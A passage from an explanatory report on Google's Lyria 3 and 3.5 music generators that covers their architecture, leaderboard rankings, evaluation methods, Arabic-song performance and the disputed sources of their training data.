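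The two approaches can overlap. In *DEMON*, Fosdick (2026) built a live instrument from an open diffusion model by keeping several 60-second generations in progress at different stages. The instrument finished about 11 generations a second on one consumer graphics card, and a change to the settings began to affect the sound after about half a second.

Neither approach is clearly better in quality either. The Lyria Team compared Magenta RealTime with Stable Audio Open on 47-second instrumental clips. Magenta RealTime's output was closer to real music on a standard statistical distance (72 against 97, lower is better), while Stable Audio Open's matched the written descriptions more closely (0.41 against 0.35, higher is better). The comparison can't show which design is better, because the two models had different training data. Magenta RealTime was trained on about 190,000 hours of mostly instrumental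 stock music, and Stable Audio Open on 7,300 hours of openly licensed recordings, most of them sounds rather than songs.

Diffusion is also well suited to editing. Evans and colleagues built Stable Audio 3 so that a user can regenerate one part of a recording while keeping the rest, or extend a track past its end. So latent diffusion alone doesn't explain why Google's API lacks follow-up editing.

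### What Google has not disclosed

Google's model card names the hardware and software used for training: Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and two of its programming systems, JAX and ML Pathways. These say little about Lyria 3 itself, since Google uses them for many models. The company has not disclosed:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a network learns in training
- how far the autoencoder compresses the audio, and what kind of network removes the noise
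- how many steps generation takes, and whether it uses guidance
- how many hours of audio Google used for training
- what the human raters and the critic rewarded
- which model writes the lyrics, and how the words reach the audio model

Published models give only a loose idea of Lyria 3's possible size. Stable Audio Open's diffusion network has about 1.1 billion parameters, and the largest Stable Audio 3 network has 2.7 billion, but neither model is designed to generate sung lyrics. Google has far more computing power than Stability AI and could have trained a much larger model, or it could have kept the model small to limit the cost of offering free songs.

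Less is public about Lyria 3.5. The card covers Lyria 3 "and subsequent versions", so the newer model probably uses latent diffusion too. But Google last updated the card in March 2026, four months before Lyria 3.5 came out, so it doesn't explain what Google changed.

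## How good are Lyria's songs?

Lyria's songs are good by the standards of AI music, but listeners tend to prefer Suno's. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a leaderboard for AI songs with vocals, Lyria 3.5 ranks fifth of 13 models. Suno v6 ranks first. Based on their scores, listeners would choose Suno v6 over Lyria 3.5 about 63% of the time. Google hasn't published its own scores for Lyria 3 or Lyria 3.5.

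### How blind votes become a ranking

A simple way to compare two music models is to give both the same prompt, play someone the results without naming the models, and ask which track they prefer. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a research platform that does this with members of the public, who can generate music for free in exchange for their votes. Its developers wanted a common standard because separate listening studies ask different questions and use different rating scales.

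Choosing between two tracks is also easier to do consistently than rating each out of five. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that people use rating scales differently and that one person's standards drift from session to session. Both problems matter less when a listener only has to pick the better song.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a similar arena. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company counts only votes from its own private evaluators, who must hear at least 10 seconds of each track. It evens out the volume so that a model can't win by being louder. The tracks last about three minutes where a model allows it, and each model writes its own lyrics, so the votes reflect songwriting as well as sound.

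A statistical method called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into one score per model, which Artificial Analysis then converts to a scale like chess's Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the share of comparisons a model should win depends only on its lead, d:

expected wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / (1 + 0.562) ≈ 0.64

The stronger model should therefore win about 64 comparisons in 100. Even a model with a clear lead loses often.

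### Where Lyria ranks

These are the top seven models on the vocal leaderboard, whose statistical method Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026. The last column shows the results of the formula above.

| Rank | Model | Score | Samples | Expected wins against Lyria 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suno v6 | 1144 | 3,037 | 63% |
| 2 | Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 3,151 | 61% |
| 3 | Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 3,107 | 57% |
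| 4 | Mureka V9 | 1063 | 3,097 | 52% |
| 5 | Lyria 3.5 | 1051 | 3,164 | – |
| 6 | Lyria 3 Pro | 1048 | 3,158 | 50% |
| 7 | Eleven Music v2.5 | 1016 | 3,220 | 45% |

Each score has a margin of error of 18 points. Suno v6's lead over Lyria 3.5 is far larger than that, but Mureka V9 and the two Lyria models could easily rank in a different order.

The near tie between the two Lyria models is surprising because Google promised better melodies, lyrics and singing in Lyria 3.5. Either the improvements are small, or they are in areas the votes barely measure, such as control over a track's length.

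Lyria did no better without vocals. In a version of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* from before the October change, Lyria 3 Pro was sixth with 1102 points from 2,959 samples, and Lyria 3.5 was seventh with 1085 from 2,208. Mureka V9 led with 1177, just ahead of Suno V5.5 with 1171. Suno v6 wasn't on that list.

The instrumental board used Lyria 2 as its reference, with a fixed score of 1000. Lyria 3 Pro scored 102 points higher, which means listeners would prefer it to Lyria 2 about 64% of the time, so Google had made progress in under a year. The vocal board uses a different model as its reference, so scores can't be compared between the two boards. Neither board includes the original 30-second Lyria 3.

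Blind votes are an incomplete measure of song quality. An evaluator who decides after 10 seconds may not hear whether the chorus returns or how the song ends. Artificial Analysis also generates one track per prompt, while someone using Gemini can discard a bad song and try again. An average across listeners and genres is also a weak predictor of what one person will like.

### What software can measure

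Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers also score songs with software. Kim and colleagues describe three main kinds of measure:

- **Similarity to real music.** Fréchet audio distance compares a whole set of generated tracks with a set of real recordings. It can't tell which of two songs is better.
- **Match with the prompt.** A CLAP score uses a model that represents text and sound in the same numerical form, and measures how close the two are. It can recognise a rock song as rock, but a high score doesn't prove that the song follows every instruction.
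- **Predicted quality.** Programs such as Audiobox-Aesthetics learn from human ratings to estimate how enjoyable or well produced a track is. Their estimates depend on whose ratings they learned from.

Programs that predict song quality can disagree sharply about the same model. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a rival music generator compared it with four commercial models. Audiobox-Aesthetics ranked Mureka V9 last of the five for both enjoyment and production quality, while SongBench ranked it first on all seven of its measures, including melody, vocals and mixing. The two programs scored slightly different sets of songs, 339 and 316 per model, but that is unlikely to explain the gap in rankings.

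Measures of prompt matching can miss differences that people hear. In *Instrumental Text-to-Music Generation with Auxiliary Conditioning Branches* (2026), one of the researchers rated several versions of a music model on 20 prompts and found some clearly worse. Audiobox-Aesthetics scores also reflected the difference, while a CLAP score for prompt matching barely changed. This is weak evidence by itself because it comes from one rater and 20 prompts, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single measure.

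Some developers ask a general AI model to listen to generated songs and score them. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) warns that such a judge may respond to the prompt rather than the music. Developers who trusted its scores could optimize their models for the wrong thing.

Kim and colleagues trained their own program to predict which of two tracks people would prefer. It was right on 71% of 2,035 test pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It was right about 97% of the time when it gave the two tracks very different scores, but no better than chance when the scores were nearly equal. Software like this can filter out bad tracks, but it isn't much help in ranking the leading models, whose songs are often close in quality.

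### An automatic test of Lyria 3

*TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 systems, including the 30-second Lyria 3. The researchers wrote prompts describing 100 commercially released tracks and had each system generate 2,000 clips from those prompts. They then used software to remove any vocals and measured how closely each clip matched its prompt and the original track.

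The overall score gives 40% of the weight to a CLAP text match, 35% to genre, and 25% to tempo and timbre. For Lyria 3 that makes:

0.40 × 0.460 + 0.35 × 0.665 + 0.25 × 0.868 ≈ 0.634

Lyria 2 scored 0.585, and the best of the nine open models scored 0.541. Lyria 3 scored about the same as two commercial models from Stability AI, Stable Audio 2.5 (0.634) and Stable Audio 3 (0.631). The differences among the three were so small that they depended on the choice of reference tracks.

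Lyria 3 improved most over Lyria 2 in text match, where the score rose from 0.380 to 0.460. This is independent evidence that Lyria 3 follows descriptions better, at least for instrumentals.

The test is weak evidence of whether people would enjoy the music. An excellent clip that differs from the reference track in genre or tempo would get a low score. Adorni and colleagues chose the weights themselves and wrote that they still need to check them against human judgements. They also didn't test Suno.

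### Google's own evaluation

Google DeepMind evaluated Lyria 3 with human listeners and automatic measures, according to the model card. It worked with music experts to design a test of how well the model represents genres, moods and instruments. The prompts included both familiar combinations and ones unlike those in the training data. Google DeepMind compared Lyria 3 with several other models, but named only Lyria 2.

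The evaluation covered four qualities: music quality and aesthetics, vocal quality, audio fidelity (how clean and clear the sound is) and prompt adherence. Google DeepMind reports that Lyria 3 "improved significantly" on Lyria 2 in audio fidelity. It also reports that Lyria 3 follows simple and complex instructions more accurately when a song has lyrics.

The card reports no result for the other two qualities. These matter most to someone who wants a good song, since a clear recording can still have a dull tune or an unconvincing singer. The card therefore gives some support to the launch claim that tracks were more realistic, but none to the claim that they were more musically complex.

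Google DeepMind also left out the scores and the number of listeners and prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the gains were. Google published no new benchmark results when it released the next model, Lyria 3.5, as 李 noted in *谷歌AI音乐再升级*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Other developers disclose more. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a blind test of another music generator by 50 people with professional experience of making music. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5 in 55.4% of comparisons and to Suno V5.5 in 50.3%, which is practically a tie. A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but outsiders can at least compare these figures with independent rankings.

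Hamed Torres and two Google DeepMind colleagues on the Lyria team, Jeff Chang and Jason Baldridge, spoke about their approach in more general terms in "Inside Lyria 3, Google's music generation model", an episode of the developer podcast *Google AI: Release Notes*. They discussed the importance of "vibe" in human evaluations and judging music through taste and expertise.

Relying on experts makes sense because software misses much of what people hear. A trained musician can notice that a bassline clashes with the melody even when every automatic score looks fine. But Google aimed the Gemini feature at people making birthday songs and jokes for friends, and their taste may differ from that of professionals. Without published results, it's hard to know how much the experts' preferences shaped the model, or whether ordinary users share them.

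### What reviewers heard

Journalists who tried Lyria 3 while its tracks were still 30 seconds long found it uneven. Elton Jones made three songs for Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini’s Lyria 3*:

- The first prompt was for "a grumbling hip-hop song bemoaning the snowstorm in New York City", with gritty beats and a distorted bassline. Jones thought the beat was decent but the rapping was bad enough to be funny.
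- The second used a photo of Jones with the wrestler Jake "The Snake" Roberts and asked for a celebratory rock song about the meeting. Jones liked this one best and thought it could pass for a real wrestler's entrance music, despite corny lyrics.
- The third was for an energetic house track at 120 to 130 beats a minute that evoked a huge music festival. The result was solid but generic.

Engadget's *Gemini can now generate a 30-second approximation* similarly found the lyrics sometimes corny and sometimes strange, though it said the instrumental parts often sounded great.

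Amante, in *How does Google's Lyria 3 music generator work?*, set harder tasks for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Each prompt combined two styles that rarely go together:

| Request | What worked | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gregorian chant over an electronic beat in 7/8, a metre with seven beats to the bar | The melody and the unusual metre | The choir sounded artificial, and its voices didn't blend |
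| A harpsichord fugue with djent, a heavy and rhythmically complex kind of metal, in 5/4 | The Bach-like style | The metal riff drowned out the harpsichord |
| Fast bebop jazz that turns into neurofunk, a dark form of drum and bass | Rich chords and quick solos | The jazz didn't swing, and the neurofunk barely appeared |

Lyria could follow instructions that are easy to state exactly, such as which metre to use. It had more trouble combining two styles, and in two of the three tests one style crowded out the other. The 30-second format may have contributed to the third failure by leaving little time to establish one style and then change to another.

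Jones and Amante describe only six tracks between them, both knew which model they were hearing, and neither ran the same prompts through Suno. Luck also matters, because the same prompt can produce a different song each time. If half of Lyria's songs were good, one in eight reviewers who made three songs would get no good ones. The reviews are useful for finding faults to look for, but not for estimating how common those faults are.

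### Which limits remain in Lyria 3.5

The most obvious complaint about the February beta was its 30-second limit. The limit is now three minutes, which is enough for a complete pop song but rules out longer pieces.

Editing has improved less evenly. The Gemini API still can't revise a finished song, but Flow Music users can revise one with plain-language requests, according to 李. Both use the same model, so the difference comes from Google's products.

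Google is vague about Lyria's remaining musical weaknesses. On its current Lyria page, Google DeepMind writes only that it is "still working on improving key capabilities," which it doesn't name, and that users should check their tracks carefully.

Google also claimed more natural singing and better pronunciation for Lyria 3.5, which could help with faults like the awkward rapping Jones heard. The near tie with Lyria 3 Pro suggests that any such gains don't often change which song listeners prefer. Genre blending is harder to judge because Amante tested only the February model. Google now encourages people to blend genres and gives "Metal and rap fusion" as an example prompt.

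## How do Lyria 3 and Suno compare on Arabic songs?

There is too little evidence to say whether Lyria 3 or Suno makes better Arabic songs. The most direct comparison, Alanbatnews' *Suno AI vs. Lyria 3*, favours Suno for expressive singing and popular styles, and Lyria for the sound of traditional instruments. This is plausible, but the news site doesn't describe the songs it based this on, and both companies have since released newer models.

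### What the comparison found

According to Alanbatnews, Suno structures songs well, with distinct verses, choruses and bridges, and keeps long songs coherent. It also captures the spirit and vocal expression of Arabic singing, especially in popular genres. Its main fault is digital noise. The instruments can blend into the voice, which makes them harder for a producer to separate later.

Lyria's strength is its clear sound. Alanbatnews was impressed by its oud, a short-necked lute, and its qanun, a plucked zither, and recommends Lyria for instrumental pieces and soundtracks. Both models produced coherent melodies in Arabic scales but were less convincing at improvisation. This is a serious weakness in Arabic music, where a player often opens a piece with a taqsim, a solo improvisation that explores the scale.

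Alanbatnews doesn't report its prompts, the dialects it tried, the number of songs or who judged them, so readers can't repeat the comparison. It also leaves out pronunciation, which an Arabic speaker would probably notice first.

The article is undated, but it describes full songs through Lyria's API as a future feature. Google began offering them on 25 March 2026, so the comparison probably covers the original Lyria 3, which made 30-second clips. The Suno version was probably v5 or v5.5, since WaveSpeedAI's *Suno vs MiniMax Music vs Google Lyria 3* dates v5.5 to March.

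Alanbatnews named song length as Suno's key advantage over Lyria, but that gap has narrowed. Lyria can now make songs of up to three minutes, while Suno v5.5 could make songs of up to eight, according to WaveSpeedAI.

### Do the technical explanations hold up?

Alanbatnews attributes many of these differences to the way each model works, but cites no sources for its explanations. Some conflict with what Google has disclosed:

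| Claim | How it compares with other evidence |
|---|---|
| Lyria manipulates sound waves directly | Google DeepMind describes latent diffusion, which works on compressed audio |
| Lyria focuses on the "physics of the instrument" | Google DeepMind describes a model that learns from recordings, not one that calculates how a string vibrates |
| Lyria's sample rate is 44.1 kHz or higher | Google gives 44.1 kHz for both Lyria 3 and Lyria 3.5 |
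| Suno predicts audio tokens, much as a chatbot predicts text | This is plausible, because Google's MusicLM worked that way, but Alanbatnews cites nothing from Suno |
| Suno benefits from a large database of contemporary Arabic songs | Alanbatnews gives no source and no figure |

These errors don't mean the listening impressions are wrong. Lyria could produce a realistic oud simply because it learned from good recordings of one.

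However, the sample rate is a poor explanation for the clear sound. It is the same as a CD's, but a recording can still sound bad at that rate. Google DeepMind also lists MP3 as the output format for Lyria 3, and MP3 files discard some of the detail in the sound to save space.

Alanbatnews names "tonal accuracy" as Lyria's main advantage but doesn't say whether it means the quality of the sound or the accuracy of the notes. A high sample rate doesn't help with tuning, because a 44.1 kHz file can hold any pitch a singer can reach, whether or not it is the right note.

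### Why Arabic lyrics are hard to sing

Written Arabic normally leaves out short vowels. The three letters k-t-b can spell *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"), and readers use the context to choose. A singing model also has to work out the vowels, and an error may change the rhythm as well as the meaning, because *kataba* has three syllables and *kutub* has two.

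Arabic has small marks for the missing vowels, and users who supply their own lyrics could add them. This might help, but most everyday Arabic text omits them, so a model may have had little training on text that includes them.

Dialect is another difficulty. "My heart", common in love songs, is *qalbi* in formal Arabic. A singer from Cairo would normally drop the first consonant and sing something like *'albi*, while a Gulf singer would sing *galbi*. All three pronunciations can have the same spelling, so a model could pronounce the lyrics correctly by formal standards and still sound wrong in an Egyptian pop song.

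Word choice matters too. In SBS's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل عالم الأغنية* (2026), a podcast episode from the Australian broadcaster's Arabic service, Arab musicians discussed how AI might affect their music. They said that besides its pronunciation, a dialect carries social associations and local memories that algorithms don't always capture. A lyric can be grammatical Egyptian Arabic and still use a phrase that no Egyptian songwriter would choose.

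Lyria may have trouble with any of these steps. Asking for an Egyptian or Gulf song is more specific than asking for an Arabic one, and supplying lyrics in that dialect is even more specific, but the model still has to infer the vowels.

### Notes between the piano keys

Arabic melodies follow modes called maqamat (singular maqam). Each maqam has a scale, typical ornaments, and typical notes for ending phrases. Some maqamat use quarter tones, which fall about halfway between two neighbouring notes on a piano.

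E half-flat, for example, lies between E-flat and E. On a piano tuned so that the A above middle C is 440 Hz, the frequency of a note n semitones away from that A is:

frequency = 440 × 2^(n/12)

E is five semitones below the A and E-flat is six below, so a note exactly halfway between them is 5.5 below:

- E-flat: 440 × 2^(−6/12) ≈ 311 Hz
- E half-flat: 440 × 2^(−5.5/12) ≈ 320 Hz
- E: 440 × 2^(−5/12) ≈ 330 Hz

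The 320 Hz figure is only a guide, because performers place the note slightly higher or lower depending on the maqam and the region.

Moving one note by 9 or 10 Hz can put a melody in a different mode. *MazzikaAI* (Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale of maqam bayati as D, E half-flat, F, G, A, B-flat, C and D, and calls the half-flat second note the mode's "expressive soul". If a music generator lowers that note to E-flat, the scale becomes that of maqam kurd, and raising it to E produces a natural minor scale, close to maqam nahawand. A melody in either scale could sound pleasant and in tune to someone who didn't know what the prompt had asked for.

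Many Arabic songs don't use quarter tones. Of the six maqamat that Du and colleagues cover, bayati, rast and saba depend on them, while kurd, nahawand and the common form of hijaz can be played on an ordinary piano. A model could therefore make a convincing Arabic pop song in kurd without being able to perform bayati. Suno's success with popular genres is little evidence of how well it handles quarter tones unless the comparison included songs that needed them.

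Google's sample request for a Ramadan fusion track is similarly easy to satisfy, because it doesn't specify a maqam and a fusion track could use only notes found on a piano.

Rhythm can be difficult too, because some traditional pieces use long or uneven cycles, such as ten beats. There is a little evidence that Lyria can handle uneven metres. When Amante asked it for Gregorian chant over a 7/8 beat, the metre was one of the parts that worked. But an Arabic rhythm also has a characteristic pattern of deep and sharp drum strokes, which Lyria would have to get right along with the number of beats.

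### Getting quarter tones from a prompt

An audio model generates sound directly, so it isn't limited to the piano's twelve notes per octave. In principle, it can produce 320 Hz as easily as the neighboring piano notes at 311 and 330 Hz. But training mostly on Western music biases a model toward the piano's notes.

Du and colleagues tested whether better instructions could overcome this habit in Lyria RealTime, Google's live music model. They didn't retrain it. Instead, they built a program that listens to someone playing a keyboard and keeps rewriting the text prompt that Lyria RealTime receives:

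1. The program tracks what the musician is playing, including how loud and how fast it is, and notices when a phrase ends.
2. It decides whether the accompaniment should support the player, answer a phrase, hold back during a long note or take the lead.
3. It writes a prompt that describes the maqam, the instruments and what each instrument should do.
4. It sends the new prompt only when the music has changed enough to justify it, because constant changes disrupted the sound.

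The bayati prompt lists every note of the scale, typical slides and ornaments, and the resting notes D and G. It also includes an instruction to avoid Western major and minor scales. The researchers wrote "E-half-flat" in words rather than with a musical symbol because the model takes prose as input.

They then replayed identical keyboard sessions with and without parts of the system. Describing the maqam, or melodic mode, in the prompt significantly increased the amount of quarter-tone music in the melodies. Lyria RealTime could evidently already produce such notes.

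A good performance in bayati needs quarter tones at the right points in the scale, with suitable ornaments and endings, so adding more quarter tones isn't enough. Two expert musicians also tested the system by playing with it, and the main remaining problem was that the accompaniment didn't follow their beat closely enough. The system's percussion was fixed at four beats in a bar, so the study didn't show how well the model handles less regular Arabic rhythms.

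The result may not apply to the Gemini app, because Lyria RealTime works differently from Lyria 3 and the experiment involved accompaniment rather than songs with Arabic lyrics. Du and colleagues also didn't test Suno. Still, the method is easy to try. A user could name maqam bayati on D, list its notes and ask for the melody to end on D, instead of asking for "a sad Arabic song".

### Music that models rarely hear

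Du and colleagues write that mainstream music models were trained on little Arabic maqam music and that their controls are poorly suited to it, but they don't quantify the shortage. Google hasn't said how much Arabic music it used to train Lyria 3, so it's unclear whether the model's problems come from too few recordings, poor descriptions of those recordings or something else.

Some musical traditions have barely been recorded. Carlos Guedes belongs to a research group that is recording and digitally encoding music from the Arabian Gulf. The music has influences from East Africa to South India but is little known outside the region, according to *Online seminar by Carlos Guedes on the study of music* (2026), an announcement from UPF, a university in Barcelona. The talk's title refers to "unrecorded music", which a company could not include in a training set even if it wanted more diverse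 data.

Even when recordings exist, their descriptions can be a problem. *AI is struggling to hear the Gulf's music*, an opinion article in The National (Guedes, 2026), gives the example of Al Ayyala, an Emirati performing art that AI has trouble recognising. Lyria 3 learned from captioned audio. If a captioning system labelled an Al Ayyala performance only as "Arabic drumming", a music model could learn from the sound but wouldn't connect it with the name, so someone who later asked for Al Ayyala might get generic drums.

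This may help explain why a model can do well with contemporary Arabic pop but badly with older or more local styles. Pop songs are widely available online, and listeners and companies have sorted them by artist and genre. A large Arabic training set could still contain very little music from the Gulf's older traditions.

### What a fair test would need

An informal comparison like Alanbatnews' can reveal mistakes such as a mispronounced chorus. Testers need more songs and a consistent method to find out how often a model makes these mistakes, or whether the other model is better.

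They could start by giving both models the same lyrics in a named dialect, so that differences in songwriting don't affect how the singing is judged. Listeners who speak that dialect could then mark mispronounced words without knowing which model they were hearing. To test the lyrics, they could use a separate set of prompts that have each model write its own.

The test should also include some songs in bayati or rast and others in modes that need no quarter tones. Software could measure whether the singer's E half-flat was near 320 Hz or had drifted to a piano note. Musicians would still have to judge the ornaments and the overall feel.

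A handful of songs wouldn't be enough to show which model is better. If listeners compared ten pairs of songs and the two models were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven comparisons about a third of the time by chance.

The results would also need a version number and a date. Google DeepMind says Lyria 3.5 has better lyrics and vocals in general, but that doesn't establish that its Arabic improved. Suno v6 beats Lyria 3.5 in Artificial Analysis' blind votes on songs with vocals, which is a reason to try Suno first. But those votes don't measure Arabic separately, and a model that wins them could still sing *qalbi* where an Egyptian listener expects *'albi*.

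## What was Lyria 3 trained on?

Google hasn't said whose music it used to train Lyria 3. It has described the training data only as captioned audio that it had a right to use. Its statement mentions YouTube and YouTube's terms of service, so the data probably included recordings from YouTube. Nothing public shows how many recordings there were or whether anyone was paid.

### Google's statements

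The first statement came in the launch post of 18 February 2026, where Yawili and Hamed Torres wrote that Google had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements" in training the model. This describes Google's attitude, and is consistent both with licensing every song and with concluding that it needed no licences at all.

The model card, which Google DeepMind published the same day, has two short sentences about the dataset. They state that Lyria 3 was trained on "audio data" with text captions. According to the card, Google also removed duplicates and screened the data for safety and quality, partly to improve "compliance", but the card doesn't specify compliance with what. It also doesn't describe a separate dataset for later versions.

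When a journalist from the music magazine Billboard asked for more detail, a Google representative first repeated the line about being mindful, according to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself* (2026). When pressed, the representative said that Google had trained Lyria only on music that it and YouTube had "a right to use" under their terms of service, partner agreements and applicable law.

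Google used nearly the same wording in its March announcement of Lyria 3 Pro and repeated it to business customers of Google Cloud. The Decoder reported that the company wouldn't share further details.

### What "a right to use" could cover

The statement names three legal bases, and they differ in who has agreed to what.

Anyone who uploads a song to YouTube accepts terms of service that give the site a licence to use it. Google argues in court that this licence extends to Google and covers what it did with Lyria, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. The musicians who are suing disagree. If Google is right, a musician could have licensed a song for AI training years before Lyria existed, without negotiating or receiving a fee for that use.

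Partner agreements are contracts with companies such as record labels, music publishers, distributors and stock-music libraries. Google has many of these because YouTube streams so much music, but a contract to stream a song doesn't necessarily allow Google to train a model on it. According to the musicians' complaint, partners have supplied more than 50 million full-length reference recordings to Content ID, the system YouTube uses to recognise copyrighted music in uploads. Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube* quotes that figure. Google hasn't said whether it trained Lyria on those recordings, or which of its contracts would permit it.

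Google has some agreements that go beyond display or streaming. Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* mentions deals with several publishers for "broad data rights". That passage concerns content publishers in general, so it isn't evidence that any music company has agreed to such terms.

Applicable law is the broadest of the three because it can cover music that nobody has given Google permission to use. The copyright on some older works has expired. For works still under copyright, a company in the United States can argue that training is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. The EU has an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works for computer analysis unless the rights holder has opted out.

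Google's statement about the training data would, in Google's view, be accurate for a song that a musician uploaded to YouTube, a stock track that Google paid for, and a famous hit that Google copied from a website because its lawyers considered this fair use. It would also be accurate if any one of these kinds of music made up 99% of the data.

### Was the music licensed?

The Batch reported that Google had licensed Lyria 3's training data and called this a significant change from Lyria 2. The same article lists the training data among the things Google hasn't disclosed.

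Google's wording doesn't support the claim that the training data was licensed. Licences may cover some of the data, but the third basis is for material without one. Readers would probably take "licensed" to mean that a label agreed to AI training and was paid, but the word could also describe music uploaded under YouTube's terms by a musician who may never have thought about AI.

Google probably didn't negotiate for all of the music. Record companies had already sued its rivals Suno and Udio over their training data, so a fully negotiated catalogue would have been a strong selling point, and Google could have advertised it without naming its partners. Instead, Music Business Worldwide observed in *Watch out Epidemic Sound* that the company has chosen its language carefully.

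Google's silence is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how much of the data lacked a licence. Some critics have gone too far. MusicRadar quoted a commenter on X who advised people to assume that Google had used copyrighted work without a licence unless it said otherwise. Copyrighted work isn't necessarily unlicensed, since almost any modern recording is under copyright, including any that Google has paid to use.

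### The datasets in Google's research papers

Google's researchers used to be more open about the size of their music datasets. *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these. The paper describes the model that MusicLM, Google's 2023 music generator, used to connect music with text. MuLan doesn't generate music itself.

The researchers started with 50 million "internet music videos" and took a 30-second clip from each soundtrack, starting 30 seconds in. They then used software to discard any clip that was less than half music, which left about 44 million. For text, they collected the videos' titles, tags, descriptions and comments, along with the titles of 171 million playlists that included the videos. These details suggest YouTube, but the researchers don't name a website in their account of the dataset.

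Agostinelli and colleagues trained the main components of MusicLM on the second dataset, five million clips totaling 280,000 hours. They trained two supporting components on the Free Music Archive, a public collection, but didn't say where the five million clips came from. MusicLM also used MuLan, so it depended on both datasets, but it learned to generate music only from the second.

A month later, Google researchers described another generator. Like Lyria 3 at launch, it made 30-second clips from text. For *Noise2Music*, Huang, Park and colleagues (2023) collected about 6.8 million audio files and took six 30-second clips from each. The labels for each file included its title and tags such as the artist's name.

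The researchers produced the longer captions automatically. They gave a language model the titles and artists of 150,000 popular songs and turned the descriptions it wrote into four million sentences about music. They then used MuLan to pick the sentences that best fitted each recording. Google may have captioned Lyria 3's audio in a similar way, but it hasn't said so.

By 2025, Google had also trained Magenta RealTime, its open model for live performance, on stock music from commercial suppliers, which *Live Music Models* calls "various providers".

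| Model | Purpose | Training audio | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan (2022) | Matching music with text | 44 million clips of 30 seconds | About 367,000 |
| MusicLM (2023) | Generating music | 5 million clips | 280,000 |
| Noise2Music (2023) | Generating 30-second clips | 6.8 million files, six clips from each | About 340,000 |
| Magenta RealTime (2025) | Generating music live | Mostly instrumental stock music | About 190,000 |

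These totals can't be added together because the same recording could be in several of the datasets, and the researchers don't report how much the datasets overlap.

### Where "44 million clips and 280,000 hours" comes from

The musicians' complaint alleges that Google copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music" to train Lyria 3. People who repeat this phrase can easily give the impression that the clips add up to the hours. They don't, because the first number comes from the MuLan paper and the second from the MusicLM paper. The length of MuLan's clips gives its real total:

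44,000,000 clips × 30 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 367,000 hours

Huang and colleagues give the total as nearly 370,000 hours. If 44 million clips lasted only 280,000 hours, each would be about 23 seconds long, which contradicts the paper. MusicLM's clips were much longer:

280,000 hours × 60 minutes per hour ÷ 5,000,000 clips ≈ 3.4 minutes

This is about the length of a pop song, so many of the "clips" may have been whole tracks.

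The complaint's wording is defensible as a list of two separate amounts. Music Business Worldwide reported that elsewhere in the complaint the musicians describe each paper individually, with the correct numbers. It is a mistake to read the phrase as the size of one dataset, and a larger mistake to read it as the known size of Lyria 3's training dataset.

### Why the papers don't settle the question

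The MuLan and MusicLM papers describe different models and came out at least three years before Lyria 3, so neither can establish what Lyria 3 was trained on. Google had time to collect new music, sign new contracts or remove recordings its lawyers considered risky. It may also have kept the old datasets and added to them.

The musicians stress that neither paper mentions a licence, consent or a rights holder. But machine-learning papers often describe a dataset's size and processing without discussing contracts, so a licence could exist without being mentioned. Still, it seems unlikely that the MuLan team got individual permission for 50 million videos, because that would have been an enormous task.

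Lyria RealTime, Google's live music model, uses MuLan to interpret requests for a style, according to *Live Music Models*. This is the one documented link between the older data and the Lyria family. The internet music videos used to train MuLan therefore appear to have influenced at least one Lyria product, if only in how it interprets words such as "salsa". Google hasn't said whether MuLan had any part in Lyria 3, which is a different system.

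The papers show that by early 2023 Google's researchers had assembled several music collections of hundreds of thousands of hours, at least one of them from online videos. This makes it plausible that Lyria 3 was trained on a collection of similar size or larger, but it doesn't establish that a particular musician's song was included. Google's lawyers relied on this lack of proof in June, when they called the idea that Google had trained on the plaintiffs' specific works an "unsupported hypothesis", which does not amount to denying that Google used the songs.

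### Reports about earlier models

In January 2024, two months after Google announced the first Lyria model, Billboard reported that Google had trained a music model on a large collection that included copyrighted recordings from the major labels. Google showed the model to rights holders after training it, without asking them first. RightsTech's *Google Trained Its AI on Copyrighted Music, Sources Say* (2024) repeats the allegation, and Tubefilter (2024) describes the resulting tension with the music industry.

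Music Business Worldwide's opinion article *Google was once at the vanguard of ethical AI music development* says that Billboard relied on four sources. It criticises Google for seeking forgiveness instead of permission, and argues that this weakened rights holders' negotiating position. A label can bargain harder before a model has been trained on its recordings.

The allegation is worth taking seriously because it has four sources, but it is about an earlier model than Lyria 3. It can't be about Lyria 2 either, which came out 16 months later, so it doesn't support The Batch's claim that Lyria 2 was trained on unauthorised music and Lyria 3 on licensed music. Google could have reached agreements with some of the labels after January 2024, and these might be the "partner agreements" it mentions, but it hasn't said so.

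Google has been more direct about other products, and has acknowledged using YouTube uploads to train Gemini and Veo, its video generator. It would be odd for Google to exclude YouTube's music from a music model unless contracts or legal caution required it.

The wording of the Lyria statement also suggests that some of the training music came from YouTube. The statement mentions Google's terms of service, which matter mainly for material that people have put on its services. If Google had bought all its training music from stock libraries, it would have had little reason to mention those terms. The company's lawyers may simply have listed every legal basis they could think of, but that is a less natural reading.

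### Have EU rules produced any disclosure?

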